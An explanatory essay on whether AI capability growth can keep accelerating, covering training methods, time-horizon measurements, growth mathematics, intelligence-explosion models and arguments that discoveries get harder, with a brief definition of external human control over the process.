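# Whether machine learning can keep accelerating, and what outside human control over it would require

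## What is growing, and what exponential growth means

In machine learning, a program acquires an ability from data or practice, without a programmer writing the rules. For several years, the abilities of these systems have grown roughly exponentially, and the systems now do part of the research that leads to their successors. The Oxford researcher Ord (2026) lists some early cases in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*: AI has found better procedures for training networks, devised a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and helped write the code of new AI systems.

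How long can such growth last, given the limits of physics, energy, data and research itself? And what would people outside the learning process need in order to direct, slow or stop it? Answering either question clearly requires specifying what is growing, because computation, test scores and usefulness at work rise at different rates and have different limits.

### How a model learns

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. The network takes in numbers that represent a text or an image, transforms them in each layer, and produces an output. The weights start out more or less random. During training, a program compares the output with a target, calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. A training run repeats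 this step an enormous number of times, and the patterns the network ends up using develop through this process without anyone writing them.

A language model's first training stage, pre-training, consists of predicting text. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment. Training then adjusts the weights to make the fragment that came next more probable. The correct answer is already in the text, so no one has to label it, and the method can therefore use much of the internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Predicting a chemistry textbook well requires some knowledge of chemistry, and the model learns a great deal this way, but it does not learn a habit of answering questions helpfully.

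That comes from post-training. Developers first train the model on example answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which each output receives a numerical reward and the model's weights are adjusted to make well-rewarded outputs more likely. Some rewards come from people comparing answers, commonly with a second model trained to predict their preferences so that they don't have to judge every output. Others are verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking the answer, for example by running the model's code against a set of tests. Because this checking is automatic, training can continue for as long as there are problems and chips. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) reports that all major general-purpose models now undergo reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, with striking results where answers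 are easy to verify. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Choosing a good research direction is one such task.

People design the network and decide how large the training run will be. They collect and filter the data, write example answers, rate outputs, and build the problems and checkers behind verifiable rewards. They test the model between rounds of post-training, decide when it is good enough to release, and then gather users' feedback for the next update. Some of this labour is already moving to machines. Developers increasingly use synthetic data, which a model generates, instead of human-written examples, and in distillation a smaller "student" model learns directly from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". People do much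 less during a run, and no one approves individual changes to the weights. For the second question, external human control means the power of people outside the learning process to see what a system is learning, judge it, and redirect or stop it in time.

### Measures of growth

The most physical measure is computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites estimates of 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for training GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, its 2023 successor. That is an increase of about 11,000 times, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A FLOP count measures how much arithmetic the chips did, but not how well the training method used it.

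Effective compute is meant to fill that gap. It is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the arithmetic, a run that uses it counts as three times as much computation. MacAskill and Moorhouse judge that better algorithms contributed a factor of between 5 and 50 from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so that effective compute rose by a factor of 10⁵ to 10⁶. These estimates are uncertain, as the wide range suggests, because researchers cannot measure effective compute directly and must infer it from how much arithmetic different methods need to reach a chosen level of performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that physical computation and algorithmic efficiency work together, so a huge gain in one might not make up for no gain in the other. Ord doubts that current methods, even with unlimited effective compute, would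 produce a system that is good at work whose quality no algorithm can rate.

A benchmark measures performance directly, using a fixed set of tasks. The score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right, so it can't rise above 100%. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the usual cycle, in which models soon ace a test, someone writes a harder one, and the new scores can't be compared with the old ones to draw a long trend line. High scores can also mislead. By 2018 language models had beaten people at one test of reading comprehension but were still useless for most tasks. Sometimes the questions have leaked into the training data, so the score partly reflects memory.

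The time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, is an attempt to put easy and hard tests on one scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled people attempt each task, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length, though METR has to estimate the length of some tasks. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's chance of success to task length, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. The 50% is an average across tasks, and the model's success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third,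 always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Lee (2026), gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR's confidence interval for the second figure ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite and few harder ones remained to establish an upper bound. In May METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), introduced much longer and more open-ended tasks.

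The larger limitation is the kind of task measured, which better measurement does not remove. METR drew its original suite mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and made the tasks self-contained and automatically scorable. Models did worse on messier work. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and one 2025 model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

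### The arithmetic of growth

Let A be the growing quantity and t time. Growth is exponential when the rate of change is proportional to the amount already there:

dA/dt = kA, which gives A(t) = A₀eᵏᵗ

Here A₀ is the starting amount and k is a constant. The doubling time T satisfies eᵏᵀ = 2, so T = ln 2 / k, or about 0.693 / k. It stays the same however large A becomes. Exponential growth is a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each equal step up multiplies the amount by the same factor.

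If a quantity doubles every five months, it doubles 24 times in ten years, growing by a factor of about 17 million. In fifty years it doubles 120 times, growing by a factor of about 10³⁶. A time horizon that starts at one hour would then reach about 8,000 working years after ten years, and about 10²² times the age of the universe after fifty. Small differences in the doubling time change these results greatly. If the quantity doubles every seven months instead of five, it grows by a factor of about 145,000 in ten years, less than a hundredth as much.

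A doubling time is easier to estimate accurately than a level. If every human time in METR's data were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too, but correcting them would lower the line on the logarithmic chart without changing its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times moved the horizons of individual models by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every variation. An error that grew with the length of the task would be more serious because it would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to rule out one such bias.

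Exponential growth in the physical world usually runs into a limit. The standard model of this is the logistic curve, dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling on A. While A is small compared with K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. Growth is fastest in absolute terms when A reaches half of K, then slows as A approaches K.

Growth can also be faster than exponential. People who expect this usually point to a feedback loop in which better AI helps to produce still better AI. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate itself keeps rising, so the line on the logarithmic chart bends upwards, but the quantity remains finite at every date. Ord's example is a rate of 10% in one period, 20% in the next, then 30%. Singular growth is more extreme, because the quantity grows without limit as it approaches a finite date. If the first doubling takes six years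 and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into twelve years.

The table sketches each shape with a simple formula that starts at 1.

| Years | Exponential, 2ᵗ | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Super-exponential, e^(0.05t²) | Singular, 12/(12 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 64 | 39 | 6 | 2 |
| 9 | 512 | 84 | 57 | 4 |
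| 12 | 4,096 | 98 | 1,339 | infinite |
| 15 | 32,768 | 99.7 | 76,880 | none |

After three years the first two columns are hard to tell apart, and after nine the singular curve is still the lowest of the four. This is why a good fit to past data is little help in predicting the future. For a related reason, METR declines to fit a logistic curve to its horizons. It has seen no sign of slowing, and when the data cover only the early part of an S-curve, tiny changes in them produce very different ceilings. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. Those who use singular models generally think that the model will stop matching reality before the date at which it reaches infinity, perhaps after fitting a very large rise.

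### Exponential on which scale?

Whether growth is exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. Walsh (2016) points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear when intelligence is measured on a logarithmic scale.

Chess shows most clearly that the same progress can look linear, exponential or logistic, depending on how it is measured. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly steady pace, which looks like linear progress. But Elo is a logarithmic scale. Leaving draws aside, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and every extra 120 points or so doubles the odds of winning. If a program gains 120 points every two years against a fixed opponent of initially equal strength, its Elo rating rises in a straight line, while its odds of winning grow exponentially, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16. Its chance of winning rises from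 50% to 67%, 80%, 89% and 94%, which traces the upper half of a logistic curve. Ord sees no agreed reason to call any one of these measures the natural one.

General measures of AI have the same ambiguity. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that a gain of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of general ability, goes with one doubling of the time horizon (here at 80% success), so steady gains on the index correspond to exponential gains in the horizon. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also does not always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks get harder for AI as they take humans longer, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises. Going from 3 minutes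 to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Some claims about growth remain true when the scale changes. If a quantity grows without bound, so does its logarithm, so Ord can ask whether growth is singular without first choosing between the two. This fails when one of the measures has a ceiling. For example, the average time a system runs before making a mistake goes to infinity as its reliability reaches 100%, but this means only that the system has stopped making that kind of mistake. Ord thinks the time horizon is somewhat like this, and that an infinite one would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the benchmark, which falls well short of unlimited intelligence.

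FLOP, watts and dollars do not have this problem, because everyone agrees on what doubling them means. But they are inputs, and the worry about AI is mostly about what they produce.

### Three senses of "indefinitely"

The claim that machine learning can keep accelerating indefinitely may mean forever, for decades, or for long enough to pass human ability by a wide margin. People who argue about it often mean different things.

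The laws of physics determine whether growth can continue for ever, and the figure of 10³⁶ above suggests how soon that would become implausible. Endless improvement also need not amount to much. Walsh gives the example of a system whose every gain is half the one before. If it first improves by half its original level, then by a quarter and an eighth, it keeps improving for ever but never exceeds twice that level. Whether growth can continue for decades depends on factors such as power stations, chip factories, data, and whether new ideas become harder to find.

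The last sense doesn't specify a length of time. Ord describes a possible course in which AI research speeds up as machines take it over, runs for a while at a fast exponential rate, and then levels off. If it levels off far above human ability, a few years of growth might be enough, and a proof that growth must eventually stop would not rule this out. Conversely, computation might double for decades while ability stalls on tasks that no program can check. Even a constant speedup could cause trouble for the people trying to supervise AI. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, each year would bring as much progress as a decade of human-only research, and regulators and safety researchers would have only that year to respond.

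## The case that growth will keep accelerating

The main reason to expect AI progress to speed up is that AI helps produce better AI, a feedback loop often called recursive self-improvement.

### From Good's argument to a century in a decade

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, published the argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also thought that someone would probably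 build one in the twentieth century, but no one did.

The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, added a reason to expect the process to be fast. Animals adapt at the speed of natural selection, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. Vinge thought machines that ran such simulations much faster would be an equally big step, and would create still more intelligent successors in even less time. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He wrote that if he was wrong, people would see improvements in hardware level off because no one could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it.

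Good's reasoning shows that an ultraintelligent machine could build a better one, but not how much better, or how much work that would take. The philosopher David Chalmers called the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that, within some class of systems, a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A chain reaction dies away if each neutron produces fewer than one new neutron on average, and grows exponentially if each produces more than one. In Fermi's reactor this average, called k, was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes.

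Yudkowsky sorted opinions about AI by the return they assume on reinvested intelligence. If the return is below one, each improvement makes the next only slightly easier to find, and progress gradually stops. If it is slightly above one, AI gradually takes over more of the world's research, and economic growth moves smoothly to a faster rate. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, has predicted a rate at which the world economy would double in between a month and a year. If the return is well above one and arrives quickly, a single system could improve enormously by rewriting its own software or acquiring more hardware, without waiting for new chip factories.

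The case for that last possibility rests partly on evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence apparently did not require exponentially more selection. This is weak evidence about engineering, and Yudkowsky calls his short version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. His other argument seems stronger to the extent that it identifies a real difference between people and machines. Agriculture, science and computers all made people more productive, but no one could use those gains to enlarge their brain or speed up their neurons. An AI system could make equivalent changes to itself. But this doesn't show how hard those improvements would be to find.

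MacAskill and Moorhouse's version of the argument, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, depends on the amount of research labour, so it does not require a machine that surpasses every human. The world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour. Much of this growth comes from trends in training. As of early 2025, the computation used in the largest training runs had been growing about 4.5-fold a year, the computation required for a given performance was falling by a factor of three a year, and improvements after pre-training added perhaps another factor of three. The combined effect was like increasing training computation more than thirtyfold every year.

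At first this growth adds little to total research labour, because AI does so little of the work. Suppose human research labour grows by 4% a year, while AI labour starts at a hundredth of the human amount and grows tenfold a year. The total rises by 13% in the first year, 83% in the second and more than 400% in the third. Growth in the total can accelerate like this without a feedback loop, as long as AI labour keeps growing at a steady exponential rate until it rivals human labour and is good enough to replace it.

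MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up most, and fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, to speed up less. They also expect human decisions to lag behind. For example, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours if the last century had happened ten times faster.

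### Three feedback loops

AI can contribute to better AI through feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. In the software loop, AI systems get more from existing chips. They might make pre-training more efficient, find better ways to fine-tune a model, or improve its scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. In the chip technology loop, AI helps to design better chips or better processes for making them, so that each chip does more arithmetic. In the chip production loop, more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more factories and chips to train and run more AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that this last loop can operate through the growth of a whole economy or just through the revenue of one AI company, and they consider it obvious that the latter is already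 happening.

The gains from these loops multiply. If AI doubles the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the efficiency of the software, effective compute rises eightfold. Each loop has its own limits, such as the supply of electricity or the physics of transistors.

The loops also run at very different speeds. A loop's generation time is how long one pass takes. Ord's examples range from seconds for redesigning a scaffold, through months for improving pre-training, to decades for developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest features on current chips. The software loop attracts the most attention because it can run without new factories.

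The simplest mathematical version of the argument concerns chip technology. It comes from the American mathematician Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Computing speeds had been doubling at regular intervals, a trend known as Moore's law, and human researchers did the work behind it. Suppose AI systems take over this work, and the first doubling takes them two years. They run on the chips they are improving, so they now think twice as fast and achieve the next doubling in one year. The one after takes six months. The total time is

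2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

because each doubling uses up half of the time remaining before the four-year mark. In the model, computing speed becomes infinite at that point.

The example soon stops being realistic. The tenth doubling would take about a day and a half, and the twentieth about two minutes. Perhaps very fast researchers could design a chip in two minutes, but no one could manufacture and install it in that time.

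The roboticist Hans Moravec later worked out that the conclusion holds without exact doubling, as long as speeds grow quadratically, so that machines of generation n are n² times as fast as those of the first. The times for successive generations then shrink as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and their sum is finite. If speeds grow only in proportion to n, the times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so the model never reaches infinity.

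A more serious problem with Solomonoff's example is that it assumes every doubling requires the same amount of research. Ord notes that Moore's law has required more and more labour and capital to continue.

### A model in which ideas get harder to find

Economists have a standard way to represent this rising cost. In 1995 Charles Jones published a model of how research raises productivity, which economists call semi-endogenous growth theory, and several recent studies apply it to AI. In the version that Ord explains, the central equation is

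dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it does per unit of computation, and dA/dt is the speed at which research improves it. L is the amount of research labour, and δ sets how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β, which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is clearer after dividing both sides by A:

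(dA/dt)/A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

The left-hand side is now the percentage growth rate. With a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls as A rises. If β is 0.5, software that is four times as efficient improves at half the percentage rate. Steady growth therefore requires ever more researchers, as economists have found in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

Now suppose AI does all the research. Let C be the computation available for it. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C·A. Substituting this into the first equation gives

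dA/dt = δ (C·A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

An exponent of exactly 1 on A gives exponential growth. If C is constant, growth is therefore super-exponential when λ is greater than β, and slower than exponential when λ is less than β. This is because doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ, but it also makes each further percentage gain 2^β times harder.

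The table works through three cases with illustrative values. Computation is constant, and the first doubling of efficiency takes one year in each case.

| | λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 | λ = β | λ = 0.5, β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent on A | 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Time for 2nd doubling | 0.84 years | 1 year | 1.19 years |
| Time for 5th doubling | 0.5 years | 1 year | 2 years |
| Time for 10th doubling | 0.21 years | 1 year | 4.8 years |
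| Total for ten doublings | 5.2 years | 10 years | 24.6 years |

When λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 16% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 6.3 years. When λ is 0.5 and β is 0.75, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, though efficiency still increases about a thousandfold in 25 years.

Growth does not have to slow when λ is less than β, because computation, which the table holds constant, can also grow. If computation grows exponentially, efficiency eventually grows exponentially too, at λ/(β − λ) times the growth rate of computation. With the values in the right-hand column, efficiency would grow twice as fast as computation. A software loop too weak to accelerate by itself could therefore still support decades of exponential growth, as long as people or machines kept building chips at an exponentially increasing rate.

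Researchers can estimate λ/β for real AI research without measuring λ and β separately. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, additional research effort exactly offsets the increasing difficulty, so λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues count computation for experiments as well as staff in research effort, and estimate that efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. That gives a ratio of about 1, almost exactly on the line between speeding up and slowing down. But the data are poor. In one estimate they cite, efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would make the ratio about 2.

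The model also simplifies a great deal. It assumes that AI labour can replace every other input to research, including the computation used for experiments, which probably makes it too optimistic about acceleration. But A measures only efficiency, so, as Ord points out, the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour with no increase in the AI researchers' intelligence. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since these researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

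### Several loops at once

Growth can accelerate even if the software loop is too weak to cause this by itself. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the standard model to a network of research sectors, in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive and economic growth funds more research. In this model, growth becomes super-exponential if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

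Cunningham and colleagues express the condition using a matrix. Each entry shows how much faster, in percent, one input improves when that input or another gets 1% better. Growth accelerates by itself if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is greater than 1. In an invented example with two technologies, 1% better software speeds up software progress by 0.8% and chip progress by 0.3%, while 1% better chips speed up software progress by 0.4% and chip progress by 0.5%. Neither technology could accelerate alone, because 0.8 and 0.5 are both less than 1, but the two can accelerate together because the eigenvalue is about 1.03. If software improves by 10% and chips by 5.7%, software progress speeds up by 10.3% and chip progress by 5.8%. Each pace rises by a larger percentage than the technology itself, so the percentage growth rates increase.

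Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress. If AI fully automates software research and just 5% of research in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks, where progress has to wait for tasks that AI can't yet do, don't change this result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Whether it would spread that fast is one of the main disagreements with people who expect growth to slow. The six-year figure assumes full automation of software research, so it is not a forecast of a singularity six years from now.

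Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough today, when people still do much of the work. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, where one point corresponds to roughly 15% more effective compute. Since they put the return to research effort at about 1, each one-point gain would have to make research at least 15% more productive for acceleration to sustain itself. In a survey, engineers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. That works out to about 9% per point, which is below the 15% threshold, and the engineers probably overestimated the benefit.

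The 9% per point figure is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research, so the latest gains may have been worth more. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is probably rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their calculation seems to be decent evidence that the loop was too weak to sustain acceleration over that period, but not that it will remain too weak.

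Cunningham and colleagues also describe how acceleration could begin and then stop, which they call a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Total computation falls quickly at first. But even if the improved process eventually needs no computation, the other half remains, so overall efficiency has only doubled. Progress then stalls unless AI learns to improve the other process too. They expect AI to help most where improvements are easy to check, such as in making models run faster, and less in designing new kinds of network.

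### Why the length of a loop matters

Serious advocates of this view do not expect real-world growth to reach infinity, as it can in the models above. Vinge used "singularity" to mean a point beyond which our existing ways of understanding the world stop working. Yudkowsky's most explosive scenario includes a stage where the easy improvements run out. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the idea of a technological singularity, thought a mathematical singularity unlikely because it is hard to see how a finite world could contain infinite knowledge.

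It is still useful to know what produces the infinity, because this shows which features of the real process determine how explosive it is. Ord starts with a general equation, dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. If A is rising at speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the date at which A becomes infinite:

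t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

Growth is singular if this integral is finite. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the integral equals 1, so A reaches infinity after one unit of time. If f(A) = A, the integral is infinite and growth is exponential. In the standard research model, f is a constant times a power of A. The integral is then finite whenever the exponent is greater than 1, so any super-exponential growth in that model is also singular.

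This is not true of all functions. If f(A) = A log A, growth is faster than any exponential, but the integral is infinite and A remains finite at every date. Ord suggests this could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution is proportional to log A, because they benefit slightly from each other's discoveries. But only a narrow range of functions behaves this way, and even mild duplication of work could push growth outside that range.

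Ord's more important objection is that equations of this kind treat improvement as continuous, with every tiny gain in ability immediately speeding up the search for the next one. In practice, an improved training method helps only after someone has used it to train a new model and that model has done some research. Progress therefore goes in steps, like the feedback howl between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound gets louder about every tenth of a second, which is how long it takes to travel back to the microphone.

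If every step takes the same time, singular growth is impossible, because only a finite number of steps can happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be fast. If some measure of ability started at 2 and squared itself every six months, it would exceed 10³⁰⁸ after five years, but it would be finite then and at every later date.

Singular growth requires infinitely many steps in a finite time, so generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite. Ord proves that growth is singular exactly when this sum is finite and A increases without limit as the number of passes round the loop grows. Solomonoff's example satisfies both conditions because its generation times halve.

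The size of the improvement in each pass has little effect on whether growth is singular. If Tₙ = 1/n, the sum is infinite, and growth is not singular even if every pass multiplies A by 2^A. If Tₙ = 1/n^1.01, the sum is finite, and growth is singular even if the nth pass adds only 1/n to A. Doubling times can hide this because they combine the length of a pass with the size of its gain. A doubling time can fall towards zero while the length of a pass stays the same, because each pass achieves more.

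Fermi's reactor shows that generation time also matters when growth does not approach infinity. About 0.6% of its neutrons emerged late, from the decay of fission products. Without them k, the return per generation, would have been below one, so the reaction could grow only as fast as they arrived. Yudkowsky notes that if k had been 1.0006 counting only the neutrons released immediately, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. Fermi would have had far less time to react with the same k.

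Ord thinks it highly unlikely that AI's generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Researchers Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who considered a version of the software loop in which each AI system shortens the time needed to train the next, also expect training time to reach a minimum eventually. Some loops, such as an agent redesigning its own scaffold, are already very short, but they affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. Ord therefore expects their gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

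His result also means that no finite stretch of data can show whether growth is singular, because that depends on how f(A) or the generation times behave all the way to infinity. A finding like that of Cunningham and colleagues is some evidence about whether growth will accelerate from here, but it can't show how the process ends. Near the dividing line, small differences in the true values lead to completely different outcomes, and measurements of AI capability are rough. Ord suggests also tracking how quickly generation times are falling and how much further they could fall, and thinks governments might require leading AI companies to report them.

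### From human speed to machine speed

If generation times have a minimum, an intelligence explosion accelerates only temporarily. In the course Ord describes, growth is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times shrink and the growth rate climbs. Once AI does all the research and generation times reach their minimum, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed, until ability levels off.

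As a made-up example, suppose each pass round the loop improves AI by 50% on some measure. The first pass takes 12 months, and each later one takes 30% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. After seven passes, which take about three years, AI has improved about 17-fold and passes have reached their minimum length. Another year at that speed improves it by a further factor of 130, so most of the rise comes after growth has stopped accelerating.

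The machine-speed phase is exponential only if each pass improves ability by a constant percentage. If each pass added a constant amount, growth would become linear once generation times reached their minimum. Ord finds it quite plausible that the percentage is constant but doesn't claim to have shown it.

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could stop well below the limits of intelligence itself, though people sometimes assume it would continue until it reached them. Even the best possible neural network may be far from the best use of the computation it runs on, and the available training data may lack information about many subjects. Growth could also stall before reaching any of these limits because of weaknesses in the AI system that started it.

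## The case that growth will slow before long

Most sceptics about an intelligence explosion expect AI to keep improving. They mainly argue that any acceleration will be brief, because discoveries get harder and some parts of research stay slow. Walsh, for example, predicted in 2016 that machines would surpass human intelligence in 30 or 40 years, but he thought runaway growth improbable.

### Exponential growth that bends

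The simplest argument comes from the history of other technologies. The MIT physicist Gershenfeld (2015) argues in *Yes, But* that disruptive technologies grow exponentially from the start, but people overlook the first doublings because the totals are small. Once the totals are large, the same steady growth looks like a revolution, and people make extravagant promises and warnings. Limits usually take effect around then, turning the exponential into an S-curve.

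World population growth sped up and then slowed. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, recalls a famous 1960 model in which population reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but growth then slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations expected population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

The pattern is of little help in predicting when a particular technology will slow down. Gershenfeld wrote in 2015 that AI was already going through it. If he meant that AI had reached the point where growth slows, he was wrong, because training computation and time horizons have grown enormously since then.

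S-curves can also follow one another. If each new method improves performance tenfold before levelling off, and a successor arrives every five years, the overall trend is exponential even though each part is an S-curve. AI developers have already made one such change by adding reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to pre-training. But the trend continues only if successors keep arriving on time, and they may become more expensive to find.

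### Why discoveries get harder

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012) that exponentially growing resources have produced only linear progress in science. The number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900, then grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century. Yet he judged that physics advanced no further between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940.

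Chollet supported this impression with a simulation. A field contains 100 possible discoveries. Each has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers take turns, and each has 100 points of effort to use on the remaining discoveries that add up to the most impact. On average, the first researcher achieved an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concluded that discovery gets exponentially harder.

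He then applied this to an AI that improves itself. The AI's accumulated knowledge speeds up its research, but each discovery adds a fixed fraction less than the last. Its total knowledge therefore approaches a ceiling, and so does its speed. It could sustain even linear progress only if someone supplied it with exponentially growing computing power.

The simulation doesn't really support this conclusion. If impact had fallen exponentially, the third researcher would have achieved about 120. The results are much closer to a square-root law, in which four times the effort produces twice the total impact, giving 801, 332 and 255 for the first three researchers. Under that law, exponentially growing effort would produce exponential progress, at half the rate, until the field began to run out of discoveries. An AI whose research speed was proportional to its accumulated knowledge would progress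 linearly over the same period. Chollet told readers to treat the model as something they had read "on a random blog", and acknowledged that growth could look exponential at first if enough big discoveries remained.

Economists have better evidence that discoveries get harder to make. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures research productivity, the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. The density of computer chips grew by about 35% a year from the early 1970s to 2014, but the number of researchers needed to sustain that rate rose 18-fold. Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

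| | Annual fall in research productivity | Years to halve | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 5.3% | 13 | 3.4 |
| Chip density (Moore's law) | 6.8% | 10 | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 6.2–9.9% | 7–11 | 4.5–7.2 |
| Soybean yields | 4.4–7.3% | 9–16 | 3.8–6.3 |
| Heart disease treatment | 3.7–7.2% | 10–19 | – |
| Sales of listed US firms | 11.1% | 6 | 1.1 |

The ranges come from alternative measures of research. The trend has a few exceptions, such as one measure for cotton that shows research productivity rising. The figure for the whole economy matters for the argument about successive S-curves because it includes the invention of entirely new fields. New technologies kept arriving and growth stayed fairly steady, but only because the country kept adding researchers.

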